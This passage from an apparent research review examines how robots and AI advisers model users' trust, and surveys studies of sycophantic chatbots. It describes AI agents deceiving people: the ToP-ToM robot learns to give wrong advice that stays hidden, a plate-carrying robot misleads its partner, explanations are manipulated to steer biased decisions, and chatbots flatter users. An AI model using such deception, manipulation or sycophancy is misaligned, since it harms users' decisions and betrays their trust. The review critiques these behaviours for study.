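The robots in the earlier experiments tracked what people believed about balls, toys or bricks. A robot can also estimate what a person believes about the robot itself, in particular how reliable they think it is. This estimate is a second-order belief, a belief about another agent's belief about oneself. The person's belief may be false. For example, someone who happened to see a reliable robot's only two mistakes will probably underrate it.

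A robot that estimates how much a person trusts it could explain its reasoning when the person underrates it and state its uncertainty when the person overrates it. It could also use the estimate to predict when it can mislead the person without getting caught.

### A simple rule for estimating trust

Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a robot cannot observe trust directly. Their robot infers it from what the person does, and may act to change it if that will help the team later. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, use a rule that needs only the robot's record:

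estimated trust = α / (α + β)

Here α represents the person's good experiences with the robot and β the bad ones. The model treats trust as a probability distribution, and this formula gives its mean. Each failure adds 20 to β but each success adds only 10 to α, because earlier research found that failures affect trust more than successes do. The run below uses one of the paper's starting points and an invented series of results.

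| Robot's latest result | α | β | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 50 | 66.7% |
| Success | 110 | 50 | 68.8% |
| Failure | 110 | 70 | 61.1% |
| Success | 120 | 70 | 63.2% |
| Success | 130 | 70 | 65.0% |
| Success | 140 | 70 | 66.7% |

Four successes and one failure leave trust where it started. Under this rule, trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time settles at about 67%. If trust means expected reliability, people keep underrating the robot however long they work with it. Each result also changes the estimate less as experience accumulates, so an early failure damages trust more than a late one.

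### Ignoring a distrusted robot, or doing the opposite

To plan its advice, the robot also needs an assumption about what people do when they distrust it. Guo and colleagues compared a "disuse" model, in which distrustful people ignore the robot and decide for themselves, with a "reverse psychology" model, in which they do the opposite of what it recommends.

In a simulated mission, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site, then recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear, which prevents injury but takes extra time. If trust is 33% and the person does the opposite of the advice 67% of the time, the robot can get them to wear the gear more often by advising against it.

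A robot that assumed reverse psychology and was rewarded only for the mission gave such misleading advice. When trust was near 50%, where its advice had the least influence, it tended to lower trust, because failures change trust faster than successes do. A robot that assumed disuse never misled anyone, because false advice cannot steer a person who ignores it.

The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions in which trust started at 33% and the robot had accurate sensors. Cost combines injuries and lost time, so lower is better.

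| Robot's assumption about distrustful people | Reward | Final trust | Cost if people do the opposite | Cost if people ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite | Mission only | 22% | 768 | 809 |
| They do the opposite | Mission plus a bonus for gaining trust | 35% | 833 | 763 |
| They ignore it | Mission only | 48% | 878 | 711 |

Misleading advice helped only if people did the opposite of what the robot advised. If they ignored the robot, the manipulative version performed worst and ended with the least trust. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology with one another, but they did not test whether people respond to robots this way.

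### ToP-ToM: a deceptive adviser in a card game

*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) studies the problem in a simplified version of the card game Cheat. A human and a robot play as a team against a human opponent, who lays cards face down and says what they are. The robot advises its teammate whether to call "cheating", and the teammate decides. Unknown to the teammate, the robot knows whether the opponent has cheated.

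Both humans were simulated. The simulated teammate's choice depends on its trust in the robot, T, and on how risky a call looks from the cards, p, both between 0 and 1. The paper's formulas simplify to:

log-odds of calling = T − p, if the robot advises calling

log-odds of calling = 1 − T − p, if the robot advises against it

Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance. With T = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the teammate calls 43% of the time when the robot advises calling and 57% of the time when it advises against it. With T = 0.8, these figures swap. The researchers built this response into the teammate, so reverse psychology works on it whenever trust is below one half. The simulation shows that a robot can learn to exploit a person who responds this way, but it doesn't show that such people exist.

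Yu and colleagues recorded 8,000 games in which the robot gave random advice, then used part of this data to train three robots by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices to earn more reward. All three earned 0.1 points for each card the opponent gained or the teammate lost. They differed in whether trust earned a bonus:

- the *team-performance* robot received no bonus
- the *global-trust* robot always received a bonus equal to its estimate of trust
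- the *ToP-ToM* robot received that bonus only while the estimate was below 0.5

In both the formula and the discussion of the results, trust counts only when it is low, although one sentence in the paper reverses this ToP-ToM condition. The researchers call high trust a true belief about the robot's performance and low trust a false one. These labels are questionable, because a robot that often gives deliberately wrong advice deserves low trust.

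In the table, accuracy is how often the teammate judged the opponent's move correctly. The last two columns count successful uses of reverse psychology.

| Robot | Accuracy, low trust | Accuracy, high trust | Accuracy overall | Reverse psychology, opponent cheating | Reverse psychology, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 53% | 62% | 61% | – | – |
| Team performance | 73% | 74% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
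| Global trust | 54% | 70% | 68% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 42% | 72% | 63% | 192 | 1,468 |

When the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against a call so that the distrustful teammate makes one. The teammate then turns over the cards and sees that the advice was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the robot advises a call and the teammate refuses, so the cards stay face down and nobody finds out that this advice was wrong too.

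ToP-ToM used the detectable trick 94% less often than the team-performance robot, but used the undetectable one more than three times as often. Yu and colleagues present this as a good balance between trust and performance, and say the best policy is to use reverse psychology only against an honest opponent. The method protects the teammate's trust partly by hiding the deception better.

It also reduced the team's accuracy considerably. Overall, ToP-ToM did only two percentage points better than random advice, and it did worse than random advice when trust was low.

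The bonus may be partly responsible, because its shape favours keeping trust just below one half. It is worth nearly as much as five cards at an estimated trust of 0.49, but nothing at 0.51. If the overall accuracies are averages over all decisions, about 30% of decisions with ToP-ToM were made at low trust, compared with somewhere between 6% and 20% with the global-trust robot. This is consistent with the bonus keeping trust low, though the paper does not report the trust levels needed to confirm it.

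A bonus for changes in trust avoids this problem. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give trust a score and pay the robot the difference between its score after each round and its score before. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, the intermediate scores cancel out:

total bonus = final trust score − starting trust score

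The robot gains nothing by staying at a particular level of trust. The researchers also prove a limit on how much expected task reward the robot will give up to gain trust. If the trust score runs from 0 to 5 points, for example, the limit is 5 points. They tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, again without real people. Like the ToP-ToM bonus, the method rewards trust, so it gives the robot no direct reason to avoid a deception that nobody would notice.

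Yu and colleagues warn that a person's trust will collapse when they discover the robot's deception, but their simulation does not include such a collapse. When the cards show that advice about a cheating opponent was bad, β rises by 0.8, as it would after an honest mistake. The warning is still plausible because moral trust fell sharply after the deliberate violations in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*.

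### A robot that takes advantage of trust

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study trust in a different sense. In their model, a person who trusts the robot believes that it pursues its goal without choosing its actions to influence anyone. The robot knows what the person wants, while the person has to infer what the robot wants from its behaviour.

In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. In each round, one of them can carry up to two plates. Both want plates on the table but would rather the other carried them. Each one's score is the number of plates on the table, minus a penalty for each round in which they carried any. The robot's penalty is 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carried in that round, and the person's is 0.25 times the square of the number they carried.

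The robot's best plan depends on which of four models of the person it uses. In the table's example, the person starts out fairly confident that carrying is easy for the robot.

| The robot assumes that the person... | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| already knows its costs | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| can be taught to believe anything about its costs | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
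| is rational and knows it may try to influence them | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| is trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

With a trusting person, the robot brings only one plate. The person concludes that carrying plates must be hard for it and fetches two more. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot misleads the person because that is the best way to reach its own goal, given how the person interprets its actions, though nobody programmed it to deceive.

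This kind of influence need not harm the person. In another simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a target, and both wanted to get it there with little effort. The robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to take over. Both did better overall than under the two other strategies tested, which used the first two models in the table above. But if the robot wrongly assumed that the person would learn from its actions, it could do worse than it would have with those strategies.

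Losey and Sadigh then ran a study in which 10 volunteers used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a simulated cart, which a virtual robot also pushed. In five trials, the robot always helped to keep the pendulum upright. In another five, it unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that the participant would take over. The robot that unbalanced the pendulum followed a fixed rule inspired by the trusting model, and did not estimate anyone's trust.

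Participants controlled the cart for more of the time when the robot unbalanced the pendulum (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05). They felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05 out of 7, p = 0.38). But they were much less inclined to believe that the disruptive robot wanted the pendulum upright (3.45, against 5.60 for the other robot), although the researchers had defined that as part of its goal. The tests on these ratings count two answers from each participant as separate observations, so they overstate the certainty, but the gap in beliefs about what the robots wanted is large.

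The extra effort is weaker evidence that the robot exploited trust, because people have to act when a pendulum is falling, whatever they think of the robot's motives. The study also had no condition with random disturbances for comparison. Losey and Sadigh suggest using such robots in rehabilitation, where too much help can stop patients from making an effort. A patient might well accept this if told about it in advance.

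### Changing the advice when trust is very low or very high

Some AI advisers use information about trust to improve people's decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI with its accuracy set at 71%, or 64% for an overconfident version.

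Reliance depended heavily on the trust participants had reported after the previous problem. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then changed what the AI did at moments of low or high trust. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

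| Trust | Intervention | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | An explanation supporting the AI's answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Below 5 | The message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | A compulsory 10-second pause after the advice | Over-reliance fell |

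The "thinking" message was false because the AI did no extra reasoning. Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds after the advice before answering. The study did not test this wait alone when trust was low, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit.

Showing the same explanations on every problem worked less well, and always showing the supporting ones made the doctors less accurate, so the timing seems to matter. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29), which suggests why people with high trust may need prompting.

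In a final experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and gave it each user's latest trust rating. Adapting its explanations to that rating reduced under-reliance from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low, and over-reliance from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high.

The combined figures show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong. If u is the share of right suggestions they refused and o the share of wrong ones they accepted, then:

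acceptance of right advice − acceptance of wrong advice = 1 − u − o

When trust was low or high, the rate of rejecting right advice and the rate of accepting wrong advice added up to 83.5% without adaptation and 68.2% with it. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong advice therefore grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no such improvement from explanations that did not adapt to the user.

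These results are based on fewer people than the full groups. When the researchers calculated results separately for each person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough moments of low or high trust to measure over-reliance or under-reliance. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because an intervention can change a person's later trust. People who still report low trust after several helpful explanations may differ from those who report it without having received any.

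A more basic limitation is that the AI used participants' own reports of their trust instead of estimating it. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, none of their five methods worked well. One method moved its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after a correct AI answer and towards −1 after a wrong one. Another was a regression model trained on 45 earlier sessions. On 30 new sessions, the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of low or high trust. F1 combines missed moments with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

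These methods are similar to the α and β rule, so a robot that relied on such a rule with real people would often misjudge their trust. It might warn someone who was already sceptical or reassure someone who already trusted it too much. Asking people how much trust they have is more dependable, and in a separate check it hardly changed their behaviour, with over-reliance at 34.8% among people who had to report their trust and 37.2% among those who did not.

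Even a perfect estimate of trust would not show whether the trust was justified. The interventions began at fixed levels of trust, so an excellent AI would have raised doubts about its own answers once the user's trust was high enough. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability.

### Comparing the user's chances with the AI's

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) instead estimated whether the user or the AI was more likely to be right about each case. Participants judged from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first judged 20 cases alone. A program turned their answers into rules, which participants could edit. For each new case, the program used these rules to predict how the participant would have judged the 10 most similar known cases.

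The estimate gives more weight to closer cases. Each correct prediction counts as w + (1 − w) × 50%, and each wrong one as (1 − w) × 50%, where w = 2 / (2 + distance). Suppose all 10 cases are at distance 2, so that w = 0.5, and the rules get eight of them right. The person's estimated chance of being right on the new case is

(8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 65%

If the AI's confidence in its answer is 60%, the program treats the person as the better judge, even though 60% might be enough to justify following the AI in a case where the person would do worse.

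In a test with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 80.7% of their later decisions. When only the person or only the AI was right, the researchers' method correctly identified which one in 76.4% of cases, compared with 66.7% for a method based on the AI's confidence alone. The researchers had also found that people's confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so asking users how sure they were would not have helped.

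The main experiment had 289 participants and an AI that was right in 70% of cases. Three groups used the estimates in different ways:

- *direct display* showed the user both chances of being right
- *adaptive workflow* asked for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, but only when the user was the likelier to be right
- *adaptive recommendation* gave an explanation in every case but hid the AI's answer when the user was the likelier to be right

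| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI with its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% |

Only the adaptive workflow made participants significantly more accurate than showing them the AI's confidence did (p = 0.027; p = 0.078 for both direct display and adaptive recommendation). The gains came mainly from lower over-reliance. Participants agreed with wrong AI answers less often under the adaptive workflow (p = 0.017) and adaptive recommendation (p < 0.001), but the reduction under direct display was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Agreement with right answers did not change significantly, so the methods did not clearly reduce under-reliance.

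These figures measure agreement rather than reliance, since the group with no AI matched 80% of the AI's correct answers without seeing them. Hiding an answer prevents over-reliance in a rather trivial way, but it can also make people do worse. When the user was more likely than the AI to be right but the AI's answer was also correct, people whose AI hid its answer did worse than the other two adaptive groups.

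### What the model is for, and who can see it

Li and Yin (2024) showed with real people, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, that a model of the user can serve opposite goals. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's answer and an explanation. The explanations were scores showing how strongly each fact in the case, such as someone's age or working hours, supported the AI's answer. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

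The researchers then chose the decision they wanted and used the model to search for the scores most likely to produce it. Their only requirement was that the scores still supported the AI's answer overall. The search started from random numbers and used no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

When the goal was accuracy, people's decisions improved significantly in three of the four tasks: predicting income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and spotting biased text. They did not improve significantly at detecting toxic text, which people already did well. When the goal was discrimination, for example steering people to predict high incomes for men and low ones for women, their errors were significantly more unequal across groups in the same three tasks.

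Participants did not notice either kind of manipulation. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Even the explanations that helped people were made up, so a good result does not show that the system is honest.

The goal also matters in the robot studies. ToP-ToM was rewarded for cards and trust, but not for honesty itself, and it ended up with a form of deception that put neither at risk. The plate-carrying robot misled its partner to reduce its own workload. Srinivasan and Thomason's adviser used trust ratings to get people to examine its answers more carefully, and its designers judged it by whether those people then decided correctly.

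Users' knowledge that a robot models them is a separate safeguard, but it gives limited protection if they don't know the robot's objectives. In the plate example, the rational person knows that the robot may be trying to influence them. If they are also fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot, its attempt fails and they score 4, compared with the trusting person's 2. But if they have little idea how hard carrying is for the robot, it brings one plate, they fetch two, and they also score 2.

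In the card game, openness could remove most of the problem. The robot already has correct information about whether the opponent has cheated. If it told its teammate this and always gave honest advice, a teammate who believed it could make the right call every time. Distrust makes deception useful in this game partly because the teammate does not know how good the robot's information is.

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, showing people the estimates led to about as many correct decisions as the two methods that used the estimates without displaying them. Of the 59 people who saw the estimates, 14 doubted that a program could judge their ability and 15 ignored the figures, while 19 followed whichever side had the higher estimated chance of being correct. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users when an AI is modelling their trust, but they did not test the effect of doing so.

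Such a test could give all participants the same adaptive adviser but tell only half of them what it estimates and why. Partway through, the researchers could secretly change the adviser's goal for some participants, from helping them decide correctly to getting them to agree with it. If knowing about the estimates protects people, the participants who were told should notice the change sooner and accept fewer wrong answers after it.

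## Advice from language models that seem to understand the user

ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). It is a language model, a program that generates text in reply to what a user writes, and people ask such programs about their money, health and work. Two separate questions from the robot experiments apply here. The first is whether people follow an AI's advice more when they believe it has a mind. The second is what happens when the AI works out what a user believes and shapes its answer to fit, either to correct a mistake or to agree with it.

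### Seeing a mind in ChatGPT

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 US adults answer 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own choice. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier. Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt.

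Participants switched to ChatGPT's advice in 58% of disagreements. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often (p < 0.001), and those who credited it with more experience switched slightly less often (p = 0.042). The evidence for the link with intelligence is strong, but the link is modest. Ten more points of attributed intelligence were associated with about three more percentage points of switching, according to the published coefficient, while switching rates varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of more than 35 points.

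Both results are correlational, because the researchers did not change what anyone believed about ChatGPT. The intelligence ratings also included "knowing" and "memory", which are close to ratings of how good ChatGPT is at quizzes. Someone who thinks of it as an encyclopedia could rate it highly on both. The link may therefore reflect ordinary confidence in a capable machine.

Participants who said they trusted ChatGPT more on this task also switched to its advice more often (r = 0.58), so stated trust was a reasonable guide to behaviour overall. Participants who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more often. The correlation between believing it conscious and switching was slightly negative (r = −0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one.

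The researchers do not report switching on right and wrong advice separately, but the averages allow a rough estimate of how well participants judged the advice. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, the advice was right 62.5% of the time, and the two disagreed on 38.6% of questions, so the advice must have been right in about half of the disagreements. Final accuracy was 63.1%, which implies that participants who disagreed with the advice switched to it about 60% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. They could hardly tell right advice from wrong, and they could not learn to because they were never shown the correct answers. If people who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT were no better at this, their extra switching did not make their answers more accurate.

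### Changing what people believe about the machine

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, provide causal evidence for a similar split, using money instead of advice. They told 150 people whether or not a robot was capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control", and whether or not it could feel pain. In a trust game, a one-round version of the investment game, people sent more money to a robot described as able to plan. In a dictator game, where they chose how much to give away, they gave more to a robot described as able to feel pain.

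An earlier experiment by the same team, with 730 people, is correlational. Participants played both games with robots represented by six faces, ranging from machine-like to human-like. Perceived agency (the capacity to plan and act) accounted for 65% of the variation in money sent in the trust game, and perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in money given away. The p-values are consistent with a calculation on the six faces' averages. The percentages therefore describe differences between faces and are little help in judging how well one person's view of a robot predicts what that person will do.

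The causal result does not transfer easily to advice either. A robot that cannot plan or control itself can hardly decide to return a fair share, so the description gave people a direct reason to send more or less. But it was not evidence of whether the robot knew facts such as the population of Colombia.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models. In a second experiment with 604 people, the companion video had the same effect, and participants also used a language model's answers to look up facts. The main effect on reliance was that the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

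Reliance therefore did not simply rise with mind attribution. The machine video did not change which mental capacities people attributed to language models, but it seems to have made them more alert to contradictions, which they could see for themselves. That is more useful than a general drop in trust, although an answer that contains a contradiction can still be right.

### Correcting a misconception or agreeing with it

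Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) made an unusually direct comparison of sycophancy and correction by building two chatbots that drew on the same inferences about the user.

The participants were 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning, who had to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. In both chatbots, one language model, which had the solutions, inferred the student's misconceptions from the conversation and passed them to a second model, which wrote the reply. The researchers instructed the second model to be sycophantic in one chatbot but not in the other, where it usually corrected the student.

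| | Correcting chatbot | Agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average repair achieved (100% = all faults fixed) | 49% | 5% |
| Share of the work spent over-relying on the chatbot | 3% | 47% |
| Accuracy of beliefs about the program, weighted by confidence | Improved (p = 0.001) | No significant change (p = 0.51) |

Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often (p = 0.83) and brought misconceptions to both at similar rates (p = 0.52). The chatbots differed in how often their advice deserved to be followed, which an overall acceptance rate would not have shown. Most students did not notice this difference, and 17 of the 24 did not describe any difference related to sycophancy. Students also rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability.

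Correction did not always work. One student thought that a program could not be overfitting (matching its training data so closely that it does badly on new data) because it used only six features. The chatbot said otherwise, but the student ignored the advice and later judged the chatbot unreliable for giving it. Similarly, people with a false belief about a hidden ball could mistake Pepper's correct answer for a fault.

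The experiment probably shows a larger contrast than everyday use would. The researchers gave the system the solutions and asked students to begin with their own hypotheses, which gave the chatbots more misconceptions to correct or endorse. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot. Repairs made with the agreeing chatbot were not significantly better than making no repairs, but students working alone might have done no better.

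*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) examined ways to correct a chatbot's error. It randomly assigned 120 people to receive a correction from the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page. Only self-correction repaired the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. People who felt more connected to the chatbot also changed their beliefs more, but only when that chatbot made the correction. A social bond can therefore help people accept a true correction, and it might also help them accept a false one, though that would need a separate test.

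### What agreement does to trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about quarrels. Across two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

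| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were significant. The trust scores come from the MDMT, the same questionnaire on which Pepper had not scored higher when it corrected people. Here, a chatbot that endorsed people's behaviour seemed both more capable and more honest. However, performance trust in the live chat rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Bo and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects twice that size, so the similar ratings they found for the two chatbots do not contradict this result.

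Every participant received either approval or criticism, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have thought without advice. Some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. The outcomes were mostly stated intentions. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

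Higher trust is useful only if the advice is good. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people searching for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted it more were more accurate when its first answer was right, but less accurate when that answer was wrong (p = 0.028). Although this too is a correlation, it shows the risk of gaining trust by agreeing with people who are mistaken.

### Does a sycophantic adviser make people more extreme?

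In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing or estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI chatbot, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic or, for comparison, decided without advice.

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although most of its arguments supported the user's leaning. In an expert survey, 82% of 249 researchers predicted that these people would end up further apart, as would be expected if agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

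| | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth (p < 0.001). The more sycophantic one had no significant effect compared with no chat (p = 0.34). Sycophancy was still harmful because it cancelled a benefit. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

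Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to take their side and that they adjust for this. In an invented example of how this could work, someone is 60% sure of an answer, and the chatbot agrees 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong.

| What the user assumes | Confidence after the chatbot agrees | Confidence after it disagrees | Average confidence |
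|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees with 60% of wrong answers (true) | 69% | 27% | 60% |
| It agrees with 10% of wrong answers (false) | 93% | 14% | 76% |

The user who understands the chatbot learns little when it agrees and a lot when it disagrees, and remains well calibrated on average. Even this user would learn nothing from a chatbot that agreed with everything. The naive user ends up 76% confident but is right only 60% of the time.

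This allowance is much harder to make when a chatbot selects evidence instead of giving an opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who tests a hypothesis using examples that an AI has chosen to fit it. Suppose someone thinks a rule allows only rising even numbers, when it allows any rising numbers. The AI offers 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12. Both examples fit the true rule, but they make the person more certain of the wrong one. An example such as 3, 5, 9 would have exposed the mistake. In the paper's experiment, random examples that fitted the true rule did provide such counterexamples.

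The two large experiments also had conflicting results on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again (p < 0.10). Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people more willing to return. But Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may want some approval but lose patience with too much. They may also care more about approval of how they treated a friend than of how they filled in a tax estimate. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

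### Language models as teammates

Sycophancy experiments study models that use a person's beliefs in conversation. A few experiments have given a language model an explicit theory-of-mind component and let people work alongside it.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers with an AI partner in a simulated kitchen based on *Overcooked*. The partner ran on a small language model. Participants worked with two versions of it, only one of which modelled the person from their actions and messages and adjusted its behaviour to fit. The researchers also varied whether the person, the AI, both or neither could send messages.

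The theory-of-mind version did not significantly improve the team's performance, but people felt that it understood them better. They based this impression more on its actions than on its messages. In the fast-paced kitchen task, reading even a helpful message takes time away from making burgers, and teams in which both sides could send messages performed worse. Most participants found that communicating added to their burden.

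*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a pilot study of a robot whose planner used a language model, with or without a theory-of-mind component. The version with the component received the highest average trust score, but it scored only modestly higher than the version without it, and everyone completed the task with either version. The component updated its estimate of the person's goal only twice per task on average, so it had little opportunity to make a difference.

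Zhang and colleagues assessed the team's performance, the collaboration and people's impressions, and the pilot reports trust, efficiency and how well the robot inferred goals. Neither experiment provides evidence about whether people's reliance was appropriate.

### How far the robot findings carry over

Stated trust predicted behaviour fairly well in the country quiz, but people's stated trust in chatbots, as in robots, does not always match their behaviour. The results on consciousness are one example. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) also found that participants considered language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but did not donate different amounts after talking to them. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the two kinds of adviser suggested almost the same donation (£36.70 and £35.90 on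 average) and people without advice did not decide differently either. Participants also saw the more sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative.

Knowing what someone believes does not by itself make an adviser helpful. Bo and colleagues' comparison supports this more directly than any of the robot experiments, because both chatbots had the same information about the student's misconceptions. AI aids that adapt to a user's trust raise the same issue, since their value depends on how they use their estimate of that trust.

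People often rejected the robot when it was correct, but they may not do the same with a chatbot. Participants in the hidden-ball task had seen where each ball went, while a novice debugging a program has no such memory to compare with the chatbot's answer. With a chatbot that corrected them, students' confidence in their mistaken beliefs shifted towards the truth, but they did not end up with significantly more correct beliefs than with one that agreed with them.

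A chatbot lacks the face, gaze and gestures that affected how people responded to Pepper and NAO, but it can still sound human. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. In the second, participants trusted the writer more when they believed it was human, but sycophancy influenced them just as much when they believed it was an AI. For a single written exchange, this is good causal evidence that agreement matters more than these signs of a human author. We can only guess whether the same is true of a chatbot that talks aloud.

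People can reasonably infer more from a display of understanding when the system is widely competent. Participants could not tell from Pepper's success on a false-belief test whether it could give the correct price of a gas refill. A language model that explains a user's mistake well has shown some relevant knowledge, and it may also contain a lot of information about prices. Deferring to it on another subject could be sensible, but it could also be over-reliance if users assume that a model which understands their question must know the answer. No experiment described here varied a chatbot's apparent understanding of the user while keeping its accuracy fixed, so the size of the effect on reliance is conjecture.

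The effects of repeated use are also uncertain, though the available evidence is somewhat encouraging. After talking to Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots, participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did (p = 0.02). In the debugging experiment, the agreeing chatbot lowered infrequent users' belief accuracy by about 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The published coefficients imply a drop of only about 4 points for frequent users, though with 24 students this estimate is very imprecise. Regular users may have learned to allow for sycophancy, or people who are good at judging AI advice may use it more. Experiments lasting about an hour cannot show what happens after months with the same chatbot.

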